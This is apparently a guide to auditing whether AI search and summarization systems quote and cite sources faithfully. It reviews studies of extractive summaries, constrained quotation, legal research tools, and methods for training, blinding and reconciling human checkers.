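The most detailed study of how copying can change meaning is about news summaries. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) took 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles and had 16 systems summarize each one by copying sentences or parts of sentences. Those systems are now old, but the five types of problem the researchers defined are still useful to checkers. Two types involve coreference, where two expressions, such as a name and a later "she", refer to the same thing. Two others involve discourse, or how one statement connects to the next.

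| Problem | Example | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect coreference:** a word refers to something different from what it meant in the article | An article mentions that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, then that they leave thousands of pounds of trash. "That's why" an Indian army team is going up. A summary drops the trash, so the failed climbs become the reason. | 63 (3.9%) |
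| **Incomplete coreference:** a word has no clear meaning | A summary refers to "its website" just after a sentence about both a power company and the regulator that fined it. | 247 (15.4%) |
| **Incorrect discourse:** two pieces of text form a false connection | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash". In the article, they died trying to climb Everest. | 18 (1.1%) |
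| **Incomplete discourse:** a statement lacks the text that completes it | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash", with nothing for "but" to contrast with. | 171 (10.7%) |
| **Other misleading information:** the choice of sentences gives a wrong impression | A 124-pound woman beats teams of football players and wrestlers in a steak-eating contest. A summary describes the men, the easy win and the 13 pounds of steak, and leaves her out. | 79 (4.9%) |

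Of the 1,600 summaries, 484 (30.3%) had at least one problem. The counts in the table add up to 578 because some summaries had more than one.

Two of the authors and two computer science undergraduates labelled the summaries over about three months. Two people labelled each summary separately, answering yes or no for each type and marking the words at fault. They then discussed and resolved any disagreements about coreference and discourse. Whether a summary was misleading in some other way was more subjective, so those disagreements could stand. Of the 149 summaries that at least one person found misleading in this way, Zhang and colleagues counted only the 79 on which both agreed.

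To avoid counting one fault twice, they gave an incorrect reference or connection priority over an incomplete one, and used the "other misleading" label only for faults that fitted neither. An audit of quoted answers needs a similar rule.

### How much the 30.3% depends on unclear summaries

Most of the 484 summaries with problems don't state anything false. By Zhang and colleagues' definitions, only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make a summary state something that doesn't follow from the article. Incorrect coreference appeared in 63 summaries and incorrect discourse in 18, so between 63 and 81 summaries were false in this sense, depending on how many had both problems. That is 3.9% to 5.1% of all 1,600 summaries.

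Adding the 79 misleading summaries brings the total to at most 160, or 10.0%. So at least 324 of the 484, about two-thirds, were only incomplete.

The distinction matters when comparing copied summaries with reworded ones. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Ziqiang Cao and others, who found that about 30% of reworded summaries of articles from the same collection did not follow from the source. The comparable figure for copied summaries is about 4% to 5%, not 30%.

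Some "incomplete" summaries make false claims, though. An article about the Busby quintuplets, five girls born in Houston, mentioned early news reports that they were the first all-female quintuplets born in the US. It then corrected those reports, since another set had been born in San Antonio in 1959. A summary copied only the words "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets".

Zhang and colleagues labelled this as incomplete discourse because the words "born in the U.S." were missing. It also fails the "according to" test, since the article repeats the claim to correct it. So a strict checker would probably reject more than 5.1% of the summaries but fewer than 30.3%.

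The choice of systems also affected the study's average. Two of the 16 systems were "oracles", which chose whatever text best matched a summary written by a person. A working system has no such summary. The oracles averaged 0.63 and 1.04 types of problem per summary, compared with 0.05 for a system that copied the first three sentences of each article. Leaving out the oracles lowers the study's average from 0.36 to 0.29.

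The opening of an article usually makes sense by itself, but sentences from the middle depend on what came before. Question-answering systems often need text from the middle of a page, so lost context is probably a bigger problem for them than it was for the three-sentence system.

The percentages still shouldn't be applied to quoted answers. Zhang and colleagues judged the copied sentences as one continuous text, without quotation marks or separate citations to warn the reader of a gap. A modern language model can also supply the name before a quotation that contains only "she". News articles are only one kind of source, although a quick check of 23 oracle-generated summaries of medical papers found four of the five types there too.

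Automatic checks designed for reworded text did badly on these summaries. One of them, FactCC, was trained on examples that counted every sentence copied from the source as faithful, so it was likely to miss problems that arise between sentences. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the number of problem types that people found.

Zhang and colleagues built a checker, ExtEval, which looks for unclear pronouns, linking words without their context and changes in emotional tone. Its correlation was 0.54. It was right in 28 of the 32 cases where it reported an incorrect coreference, but it missed more than half of the incorrect coreferences.

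### What exact-copy systems guarantee

Some systems make misquoting almost impossible. GopherCite did this by restricting what the model could write inside a quotation. Signé and colleagues describe a newer version of the method for uses such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow the approved manual exactly.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine the probability of each token coming next. In the new system, the model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts a quotation. From then on, the software permits only tokens that continue a passage in the retrieved documents, or a closing bracket. If *S* is the text written since the bracket opened and *l*(*v*) is the model's score for token *v*, the new score is

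*l*′(*v*) = *l*(*v*) if *S* followed by *v* occurs in a retrieved document, or if *v* is the closing bracket

*l*′(*v*) = −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ gives a token zero probability. If the only date in the retrieved text is "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "August" inside a quotation, it can continue with "2," or close the bracket, but it can't skip to "1955" or write "July".

Signé and colleagues tested this with three small open models on four sets of questions. Between 98.1% and 100% of the quotations were exact copies. When the same models were only told to put quotations in brackets, the averages ranged from 64% to 87%, and one model scored 37.1% on a set of medical questions. The few failures under the restriction seem to come from tokens that combine the bracket with the next letter, such as "[S", which the software doesn't detect as the start of a quotation. On the medical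 set with the longest documents, the restriction raised the time per answer from about 2 seconds to more than 6.

The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets, which may be very few. One question was who could now become an air traffic controller in the US regardless of experience. The unrestricted system invented the quotation "anyone in the general public". The restricted system copied the single word "anyone" and wrote the rest of the sentence itself, answering that anyone could be a controller. But in the source, a personality test for candidates is "open to anyone irrespective of experience". Signé and colleagues count the answer as correct because it matches the reference answer, but a strict checker would probably fail it, since being allowed to take the test doesn't mean being allowed to do the job.

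The copied words also only have to appear in one of the retrieved documents, which may not be the one the answer cites. An auditor should therefore repeat the text search on the cited page, even for a system that can't misquote.

Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still chooses what to copy. In a test on multiple-choice medical questions, at least 98% of the quotations were exact, but only 38% to 51% matched the correct option.

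Similarly, the model underlying GopherCite could already produce exact quotations under the restriction before its special training, but raters judged only 20.7% of its answers to a set of questions asking for explanations both plausible and supported. After training on human ratings, with the system choosing the best of 16 attempts, the figure was 66.9%. The quotations were exact in both cases, so the improvement came from better answers and a better choice of what to quote.

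However, that training could do little to prevent out-of-context errors. Menick and colleagues scored GopherCite's answers with a second model trained to predict the raters' preferences. They gave it the quotation without the rest of the document so that it would have the same information as the system's users. If a quotation looked convincing but the next paragraph contradicted it, the score would not reflect the contradiction. The 66.9% figure has the same limitation, because the raters judged support from the quotation and the page title.

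### Selective quotation

Menick and colleagues list "misleading or cherry-picked quotations" among the limitations of their method. Their example is an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. The quotation can be exact, and the cited paper may contain nothing that contradicts it, so the answer would pass all six steps of the context check. They see a related problem with disputed questions, where a system can quote one side and present that side's view as settled.

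They suggest adding a second AI system that searches for quotations against the answer. An auditor can do something similar by hand if there is a log of the pages the system retrieved. If three of those pages disagree with the quoted one and the answer mentions none of them, the auditor should record this under a separate label. The answer is still faithful to the page it cites, so counting it as a misquotation would hide the fault in the choice of source.

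Some statements can't be supported by any short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which may follow from the biographies of all the presidents without appearing in any of them. A system that has to quote something may pick a passage that only seems relevant. For such claims, the checker has to decide whether the quotations, even if accurate, establish the whole statement.

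## Checking reworded answers for unsupported claims

A program can search a page for a quotation, but a reworded claim may share few words with its source. The checker has to find the passage the claim probably came from and decide whether the two mean the same thing.

It helps to read the claim first and work out what a page would have to state to support it. The checker can then search the saved page for the claim's names, numbers and technical terms, try synonyms, and read the section around each match. If the sentence has several citations, the checker should open all of them before failing a claim, because one page may contain support that another lacks. Finally, the checker applies the "according to" test.

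When a claim fails, the checker records why. The reason often suggests which part of the system went wrong. Leaving out a "may" that was in the source suggests a problem in the writing step, while linking to a page on another subject suggests a problem in the search or the choice of citation.

### A codebook for unsupported claims

The codebook below, a set of written rules for checkers to use when assigning labels, has seven labels for single claims and one for whole sentences. The examples about a hip joint, plain English and a song come from Worledge and colleagues. The two legal examples come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI research tools for lawyers. The fundraising example comes from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025). The other two are made up.

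| Label | Definition | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contradicted | The source makes the claim false. | If the page is right, must the claim be wrong? | Answer: people can sue the US over certain deliberate wrongs by federal officers only if the officers were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests. Page: the officers need not have been doing any of these. |
| 2. Taken out of context | The page contains the statement without asserting it, and the answer restates it as fact. | Does the page only report, suppose or reject the statement? | Answer: a court recognized players' rights to the content they create in the game Second Life. Page: the court was describing an announcement by the game's maker. |
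| 3. Qualifier or certainty changed | The answer drops or alters a limit or a hedge. | Would the claim pass with the source's limit or hedge put back? | Page: a drug may shorten colds in some adults. Answer: the drug shortens colds. |
| 4. Too specific | The answer gives a narrower detail than the page does. | Would the claim pass with a broader word in place of the detail? | Answer: the joint connects the "coxal bone" to the sacrum. Page: it connects "the hip" to the sacrum. |
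| 5. Conclusion doesn't follow | The answer combines facts from the sources into a conclusion they don't establish. | Could the facts all be true and the conclusion false? | Pages: Beth is Anna's mother; David is Beth's husband. Answer: David is Anna's father. |
| 6. Shared keywords only | The page uses similar words about another subject. | Is the closest passage about something else? | Answer: plain English makes information easy to understand. Page: documents from a standards organization should be easy to understand. |
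| 7. Absent | Nothing on the page states or implies the claim. | Did a search for names, figures and synonyms find nothing relevant? | Answer: a company raised no funds in December 2018. Documents: nothing about fundraising. |
| Partly supported (whole sentence) | The sources support some of the sentence's claims but not all. | Do some claims pass and others fail? | Answer: a song came out in 2013 as part of a film soundtrack. Cited passage: the song is on the soundtrack, with no year. |

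In the fundraising example, the documents covered the company's activities in 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system took this to mean that there was none. A negative claim needs a source that states it, or one that would certainly have mentioned the event if it had happened.

Claims about what a document leaves out are easier to check, because the checker can search the document. In Magesh and colleagues' tests, the AI tool in Westlaw, a legal database, generated the claim that the opinion in *Reid v. Fargo* did not mention an earlier case, *The Hesper*. The opinion contradicts this claim, because the court expressly relied on *The Hesper*.

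### Keyword matches, extra detail and partial support

The question in the plain English example was what plain English is and why people use it. GPT-4 answered from memory, and a Google tool then looked for pages to cite. One link leads to the house style guide of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards. In the highlighted sentence, the priority for ISO documents is to be "easily understandable and unambiguous", and the surrounding advice is about punctuation and the phrase "and/or". A checker can catch this kind of mismatch by naming the subject of the claim and the subject of the passage before comparing the statements themselves.

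The same system produced the "coxal bone" answer, which Worledge and colleagues count as too specific. But the term came from the user's question, not from rewording "hip", and the tool added the citation after GPT-4 had written the answer. "Coxal bone" is the anatomical name for the hip bone, so a checker who knew some anatomy would probably accept the claim. The codebook can settle such cases by allowing checkers to look up what a word means, but not further facts about the subject.

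When asked who sings a certain lyric, Gemini included a sentence saying that Lana Del Rey's song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack to *The Great Gatsby*. The highlighted passage links the song to the film but gives no year, so Worledge and colleagues mark the sentence as partly supported. But the same page lists the song among her 2013 singles and dates its video to May 2013, so a checker who read beyond the highlight could reasonably mark the whole sentence as supported.

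The codebook therefore has to specify whether the evidence is the highlighted passage or the whole page. The page is the better choice for measuring faithfulness, with a separate note when the highlight is in the wrong place. *R2VC* (2026) proposes a longer list of labels for automatic fact-checkers, including "wrong span", which would suit these cases.

The first sentence of the Gemini answer correctly names Lana Del Rey as the singer but gives a line of the lyrics as the song's title. The title on the cited page is "Young and Beautiful". This is another mistake that is easy to overlook, so the list of claims needs a separate entry for the title.

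### Claims that fit two labels

Some claims fit more than one label, so checkers need to try the labels in a fixed order. They can work down the table from 1 to 7 and stop at the first label that fits. Contradictions come first because they are the most likely to mislead a reader badly. The next four labels apply when the page contains something close to the claim, and the last two when it doesn't.

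One of Westlaw's answers was about *Doo v. Packwood*, a dispute over a ban on running a grocery store in a building. The trial court found the ban unenforceable, but the appeals court reversed. Westlaw's tool reported the trial court's view as the outcome. This claim is out of context, because the opinion mentions that view, and it is also contradicted by the opinion. Under the fixed order, the checker marks it as contradicted.

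Another borderline case concerns dying declarations, which are statements made by people who believe they are about to die. Ask Practical Law AI, a tool from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, generated the claim that courts could in theory admit them in any type of case. The federal rule it cited allows them only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. This too is a contradiction, because the limit missing from the answer rules out other types of case. "Qualifier changed" is for claims that go further than the source without conflicting with it, such as "shortens" when the source has "may shorten".

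The checker can put the second-best label in another column. Changing the order of the labels changes how many errors fall under each one, but not how many claims are unsupported. Readers can therefore compare the error rates of two audits that use different orders, but not their breakdowns by label.

The label "partly supported" comes last, after every claim in the sentence has a verdict. The claims that failed keep their own labels, because otherwise the results would not distinguish a sentence with one harmless extra detail from a sentence with one dangerous contradiction.

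### Drawing a conclusion from several sources

The "according to" test allows short inferences, including some that combine information from two pages. Worledge and colleagues use the example of a maternal grandfather. If one page states that Beth is Anna's mother and another states that Carl is Beth's father, together they support the claim that Carl is Anna's maternal grandfather, although neither page mentions a grandfather.

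A checker can accept an inference like this if it meets five conditions:

1. Each starting fact passes the "according to" test on its own page, read in context.
2. The facts are about the same people or things, at the same time where time matters. If the second page is about a different Beth, the chain breaks.
3. The conclusion can't be false if the starting facts are true.
4. The inference requires only the meanings of the words and knowledge that an ordinary reader has.
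5. The answer cites every page that the inference needs.

The claim that David is Anna's father fails the third condition because Beth's husband could be Anna's stepfather. *R2VC* labels an invented link a "hallucinated bridge." To find one, the checker can list the starting facts with a source beside each, then try to think of a situation where they are all true but the conclusion is false.

If the answer cites only the page about Anna's mother, the fifth condition fails. The reasoning is sound, but a reader who follows the link will find nothing about Carl. The checker marks the claim as absent from the cited page and notes that a second citation would fix the problem.

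These cases are difficult for systems that look for citations after writing an answer. Google's tool scores how well each source on its own supports a sentence, but neither page alone is enough to support the claim about Carl. Trying every combination of sources would soon become impractical, since ten candidates can form 1,023 sets. Worledge and colleagues suggest splitting the sentence into smaller claims and finding one source for each, but they point out that the sentence may not contain the necessary claims, just as "Carl is Anna's maternal grandfather" doesn't mention Beth.

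A human checker who judges one link at a time can make the same mistake as Google's tool. The opposite problem is an unnecessary citation. If the claim still follows after the checker removes a source, that source gives readers more to check without adding support.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Many studies use an older division with only two categories, from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent information in the source document, and extrinsic hallucinations add information that the document doesn't contain.

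One of their examples is a news article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely opponent. One summary called Khan a former mayor, which was an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combined a person and an office that were both in the article. Another changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, which was an extrinsic hallucination because that name appeared nowhere in the article.

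Maynez and colleagues asked three trained annotators to mark such errors in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They counted a summary as containing an error only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. The four systems they tested produced extrinsic hallucinations in 63% to 72% of summaries and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%.

The training examples explain part of this gap. Each one paired an article's opening sentence with the rest of the article. The opening sentences often included facts missing from the rest, and 73% of them counted as containing extrinsic hallucinations even though journalists had written them. The systems learned to imitate these sentences. The figures therefore don't measure how often a current search tool adds facts when told to stick to its sources.

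In the codebook, labels 1, 2, 3 and 5 are roughly intrinsic and label 7 is extrinsic. "Too specific" could be either, depending on whether the checker sees a distorted fact or an added one. Putting a reversed court ruling and an omitted "may" in the same category also hides a large difference in how much harm they can do.

The bigger problem is that the division was designed for summaries of one document. Suppose an answer takes a date from page 1 but cites page 2. The date is faithful to the retrieved material as a whole but extrinsic to the cited page. Neither description identifies the error, which is the wrong citation. The division also has no category for a factual sentence without a citation.

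Maynez and colleagues accept information missing from the source if it is true and improves the summary, but an audit of faithfulness counts it as unsupported. For example, one system correctly added that the mayoral election was in 2016, though the article didn't give the year.

### Missing and misapplied sources in legal research

Magesh and colleagues make a distinction that suits cited answers better. They call a correct answer "ungrounded" if its key facts have no citation, and "misgrounded" if it cites a source that doesn't support them or doesn't apply. Their example is the statement that the US Constitution protects the right to same-sex marriage. The statement is ungrounded if it has no citation, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right.

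The study counts an ungrounded answer as incomplete, along with refusals, because the answer makes no false statement about a source. It counts a misgrounded answer as a hallucination, along with any answer that contains a factual error.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to three commercial tools, and people with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. Another checker, using only the written rules, rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

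| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about these figures because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers tend to raise the error rate per answer.

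The last column also can't serve as an error rate for faithfulness, because it includes false answers and because "misgrounded" includes sources that no longer apply. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI described a standard for judging abortion laws and cited a real case that discussed it, but the Supreme Court had abolished the standard in 2022. An answer that accurately restates an outdated source passes the "according to" test. An audit of faithfulness should note the outdated source separately, since a lawyer who relied on it could lose a case.

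A source can also be real and current but irrelevant to the claim. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. It named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which another judge had decided. At the time, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

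Missing citations can be more serious than the label "incomplete" suggests. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the statements most likely to be wrong were also the hardest to check. Uncited claims are therefore worth looking up in the system's list of retrieved documents, where one is available.

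### Which errors are most common

Worledge and colleagues coded faulty citations by hand and found that the main problem depended on how the system worked. It was excessive detail when the system wrote from chosen quotations, and shared keywords when the system added citations after writing.

The legal tools differed in a similar way. Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved and assigned it one or more likely causes. Westlaw's tool often had useful documents but misread them. Errors of reasoning or reading contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI, while poor retrieval contributed to 20% for Westlaw and 47% for Lexis+ AI.

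A more recent manual audit also found more misreading than invention. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-KG, a system that turns documents into a knowledge graph, which is a database where each fact consists of two things and the relation between them, such as "Galileo", "discovered" and "Ganymede". The audit checked the relations TRACE-KG extracted rather than answers to questions.

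The researchers compared all three parts of 64 relations with the passages they came from. Of the 192 parts, 165 were fully grounded, 15 were over-generalized, 8 were distorted and 4 had no basis in the passage. Half of the relations came from cases where the graph had failed a fact check, so these numbers don't give the system's overall error rate. All four parts with no basis in the passage were in that half.

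"Over-generalized" here means correct but broader than the source. Many such statements would pass the "according to" test. For example, if a page states that Ganymede is the largest moon in the solar system, an answer that calls it a large moon is vague but faithful. Without this category, distortions still outnumber fabrications by 8 to 4, but 12 errors are too few to support a firm conclusion. TRACE-KG also has less opportunity to invent things than a chatbot, because it must take each relation from the passage it is given.

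Six of the eight distortions were in the relation, the part that corresponds to the verb in a sentence. A checker who confirms the names and numbers but skims the verb could miss the change from "announced" to "recognized" in the Second Life example.

A much larger study of AI search found the opposite pattern. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web. On its five-level scale, 30.6% of the citations failed to reflect the source faithfully. Most citations were either fully supported or wholly unsupported, with few distortions in between.

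Two differences in method probably account for some of this. If the model takes a claim from one page but links to another, the claim looks fabricated to a judge that sees only the linked page. TRACE-KG keeps each relation attached to its passage, so this mistake is less likely. The judge in the larger study was also a language model, GPT-4o mini, although Seo and colleagues tested it against people's judgements. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven ways of detecting unsupported text and found that subtle errors remained difficult even for the most capable model. A judge that misses small distortions will underestimate how common they are.

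The choice of labels also affects how much an audit can show. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers in three models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. It classed 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as the wrong paper. The judges were apparently also models, and a second one classed 10.6% as the wrong paper. The largest category, partial support, doesn't distinguish a missing date from a reversed finding.

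## Choosing the people who check, and settling their disagreements

Two people can compare the same claim with the same page, apply the same codebook and still choose different labels. Some disagreements come from carelessness or vague instructions, and training can prevent them. Others arise between careful people because the claim is borderline, and the auditor needs a fair way to settle or report them.

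### What crowd workers, students and experts can judge

Deciding whether a page supports a claim usually takes careful reading more than knowledge of the subject. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, gives an example in which a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appears in none of the cited pages. Anyone can confirm this by reading the pages, but a doctor would have to judge whether the advice is good, and the study scored accuracy separately.

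An audit needs subject experts when the source pages are hard to understand, as court opinions and clinical trials often are. But a doctor who knows that a claim is true may approve it without finding it on the page. In *ragR*, a test of software that scores RAG answers, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) told their two checkers to use only the text in front of them, without web searches, AI tools or outside knowledge, and to choose the most literal reading in doubtful cases.

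Expertise doesn't help much if the claim is unclear. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), subject experts checked claims from AI-written research reports. When the experts chose the claims themselves, they picked different ones than the model judge did, so the researchers ran a second round with assigned claims. The experts still often found the claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. An auditor can avoid some of this confusion by asking someone outside the project to read the list of claims before checking starts.

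Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, are easy to hire in large numbers, but few are suited to this work. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 experienced workers on evaluating summaries. Sixty-two failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 did well enough on the test questions to continue, and 12 of those finished a further hour of work. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found. These 12 agreed with each other more closely than three researchers did on the same task, but their judgements of correctness matched the experts' less well, so agreement among workers does not show that they are right.

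Untrained checkers may also be too generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 measures. Judging empathy is a different task, but the same leniency in an audit would make a system look more faithful than it is.

Trained students are often a good compromise. For *VISTA* (2025), linguistics undergraduates received written instructions and a video, then compared claims with documents. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement; this measure is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for any number of checkers. Zhang and colleagues, who studied copied news summaries, avoided crowd workers because they thought spotting a broken reference required some background in linguistics.

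For most audits, students or well-screened crowd workers can do the first round, with an expert available for the pages they don't understand. The form needs a "can't judge" option, because otherwise the first-round checkers will guess.

### Teaching checkers to ignore the link and read the page

New checkers bring the habits of ordinary readers, who rarely look at sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some got links to Google's top results for the text of the answer, while others got links picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

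People trusted answers more when they included citations. Random links also raised trust, but less than relevant ones, and five links raised it no more than one did.

Participants had to move the mouse over a link to see its address, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. They trusted those answers less. Ding and colleagues describe this as a fall in trust when people checked, but participants chose which links to check, so they may have already doubted those answers. Where people had looked at random links, trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. A random link therefore seems to lose its effect on trust once somebody looks at it, though the sample is small.

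A tired checker could easily give a claim the same undeserved credit. The instructions should say that a link doesn't count as support until the checker has found the supporting words, and the form should require a pasted passage for every "supported" label. The auditor can also link a few claims to pages from other questions, like the random links in the experiment, to identify checkers who mark claims as supported without reading.

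Worledge and colleagues put more work into training than most. Before hiring anyone, they rated answers to 80 questions themselves as a trial. They then invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with approval rates above 96% to read the guidelines and take a paid test. Those who did well received personal feedback, and only workers who acknowledged it could join. Thirty-one joined, at $16 an hour, and could reach the researchers by email or chat throughout.

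The guidelines rely mostly on examples. In one, the answer puts the number of countries in OPEC, the oil producers' group, at 13, while the page has 12. Another answer fails even though it quotes the page exactly. Asked about the main mineral in lithium batteries, the system quoted a sentence about isolating lithium by electrolysis, followed by "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". On the page, "these uses" refers to industrial products such as glass, grease and batteries, but in the answer it seems to refer to electrolysis.

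Training also wears off, so Worledge and colleagues retested the workers after a month's gap between the two batches of citation checks and sent new feedback to the 14 who continued. They dropped anyone who failed spot checks or rushed through the questions.

Practice rounds can give a smaller audit much of the same benefit. The checkers each label the same 20 or 30 claims alone, then compare answers and rewrite any rule they read in different ways. They repeat this with new claims until their remaining disagreements no longer come from gaps in the codebook. The practice set should contain plenty of errors, including misleading quotations, because a random sample may have too few to learn from. Practice claims stay out of the results, and if a rule changes later, the checkers have to recheck the claims they labelled under the old one.

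### Blinding when quotation marks reveal the answer type

Checkers who know which answers the auditor expects to do better may judge those answers more leniently. Auditors usually guard against this by blinding the checkers, which means hiding that information from them. An auditor can hide the system's name and the purpose of the comparison, but the quotation marks still show which answers are quoted. A checker who trusts quotations may skim them, while one who has just finished a training example about lithium may judge them more harshly than reworded claims.

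In their guidelines, Worledge and colleagues tell workers that every quotation matches its source word for word, but warn that it may still be out of context. These instructions could make workers either more or less inclined to trust the quotations.

Dividing the work is better than deleting the quotation marks, which show which words the system presents as the source's own. A program checks the quoted wording against the source. One person reads the whole answer and rewrites each claim as a plain statement, replacing each pronoun with what a reader of the answer would take it to mean. A second person sees only this statement and the full page. The lithium quotation would become "Isolating lithium by electrolysis consumes more than three-quarters of lithium production", which doesn't look like a quotation.

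The second checker may still recognize a phrase on the page and guess that the claim was a quotation, and the person rewriting the claims may introduce mistakes. This method also takes more time, so it may be worth using on only part of the sample, to see whether the results differ from those of ordinary checking.

Worledge and colleagues kept workers from checking the same question twice. They also gave each worker equal numbers of all five kinds of answer, so a strict worker lowered the scores of all five. Equal numbers don't help if a worker is strict only with quotations. To detect that, the auditor can plant the same error in a quoted claim and a reworded one, give them to different checkers, and compare how often people catch the error in each.

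### Hiding the model's verdict

Many audits begin with labels from a language model. Asking people to confirm those labels saves time but risks automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to miss problems that a system hasn't flagged and to follow its advice when it is wrong.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people checking AI answers. Each of 162 members of the public judged 15 answers about articles on threatened animals, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs chosen by a search program, and the third had a language model's explanation. The first two columns below are from the study. The other two are calculated from these, assuming exactly 30% of the answers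 were wrong.

| What people saw | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three selected paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they made very different mistakes. People who saw the model's explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which are the ones auditors need to catch. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A more neutral explanation might do less harm.

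People rejected more of the right answers when they saw only selected paragraphs, probably because the sentence they needed was sometimes missing. In an audit, checkers would wrongly label such answers "unsupported". This is another reason to give them the full page.

A similar problem can affect tests of a model judge. When Xu and colleagues validated theirs, two people relabelled 100 of its verdicts using the references the model had matched to each claim. This tests how well the model judged claims against those references, but could miss support on a page the model had not matched to the claim.

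Showing people a model's labels can make the model look better than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination. A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the display, when they could. GPT-4's average F1 score, measured against the human labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed. The suggestions didn't save the annotators any time.

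GPT-4's suggested labels also made the annotators agree with each other more. The five unanimously chose 8% of its labels when working without help, but 38% when the software had already highlighted them. High agreement is therefore poor evidence of quality if everyone saw the same suggestions. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking whether a source supports an answer, so the effect may be smaller in an audit.

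The simplest way to reduce checkers' over-reliance on a model's label is to have them record their own first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations. The checker can then see the model's label and look at the page again if the two differ. The auditor should save both the checker's first and final labels, but use only the first to measure agreement.

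### Labelling twice and settling disagreements

Ideally, two people label every claim separately. If that costs too much, they can both label a random part of the sample, which at least shows how consistent the labels are. Rehman and colleagues didn't let their checkers see each other's labels or discuss them until both had finished. The auditor should calculate agreement then, before anyone changes a label.

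The next step is adjudication, in which the checkers or a third person settle the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues offer a good model because they required their checkers to agree about broken references and connections, but not about whether a summary was misleading. Written notes made it easier to agree. A checker who saw a wrong reference had to explain the problem and enter a code such as "s2-he", for the word "he" in the second sentence, so the partner could look at the same word instead of arguing about the whole summary.

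When only one of two checkers thought a summary was misleading, the other checked it again. They could see their partner's answer but didn't have to change their own. After this review, at least one checker thought 149 summaries (9.3%) were misleading, and both thought 79 (4.9%) were.

Counting only the 79 was reasonable, but an audit should publish both figures, because a summary that misleads one of two careful readers will probably mislead some of the public. The 79 also include any cases where a checker changed a "no" to "yes" after seeing the partner's "yes". Nobody had to reconsider a "yes", so the second look was more likely to raise the number than lower it.

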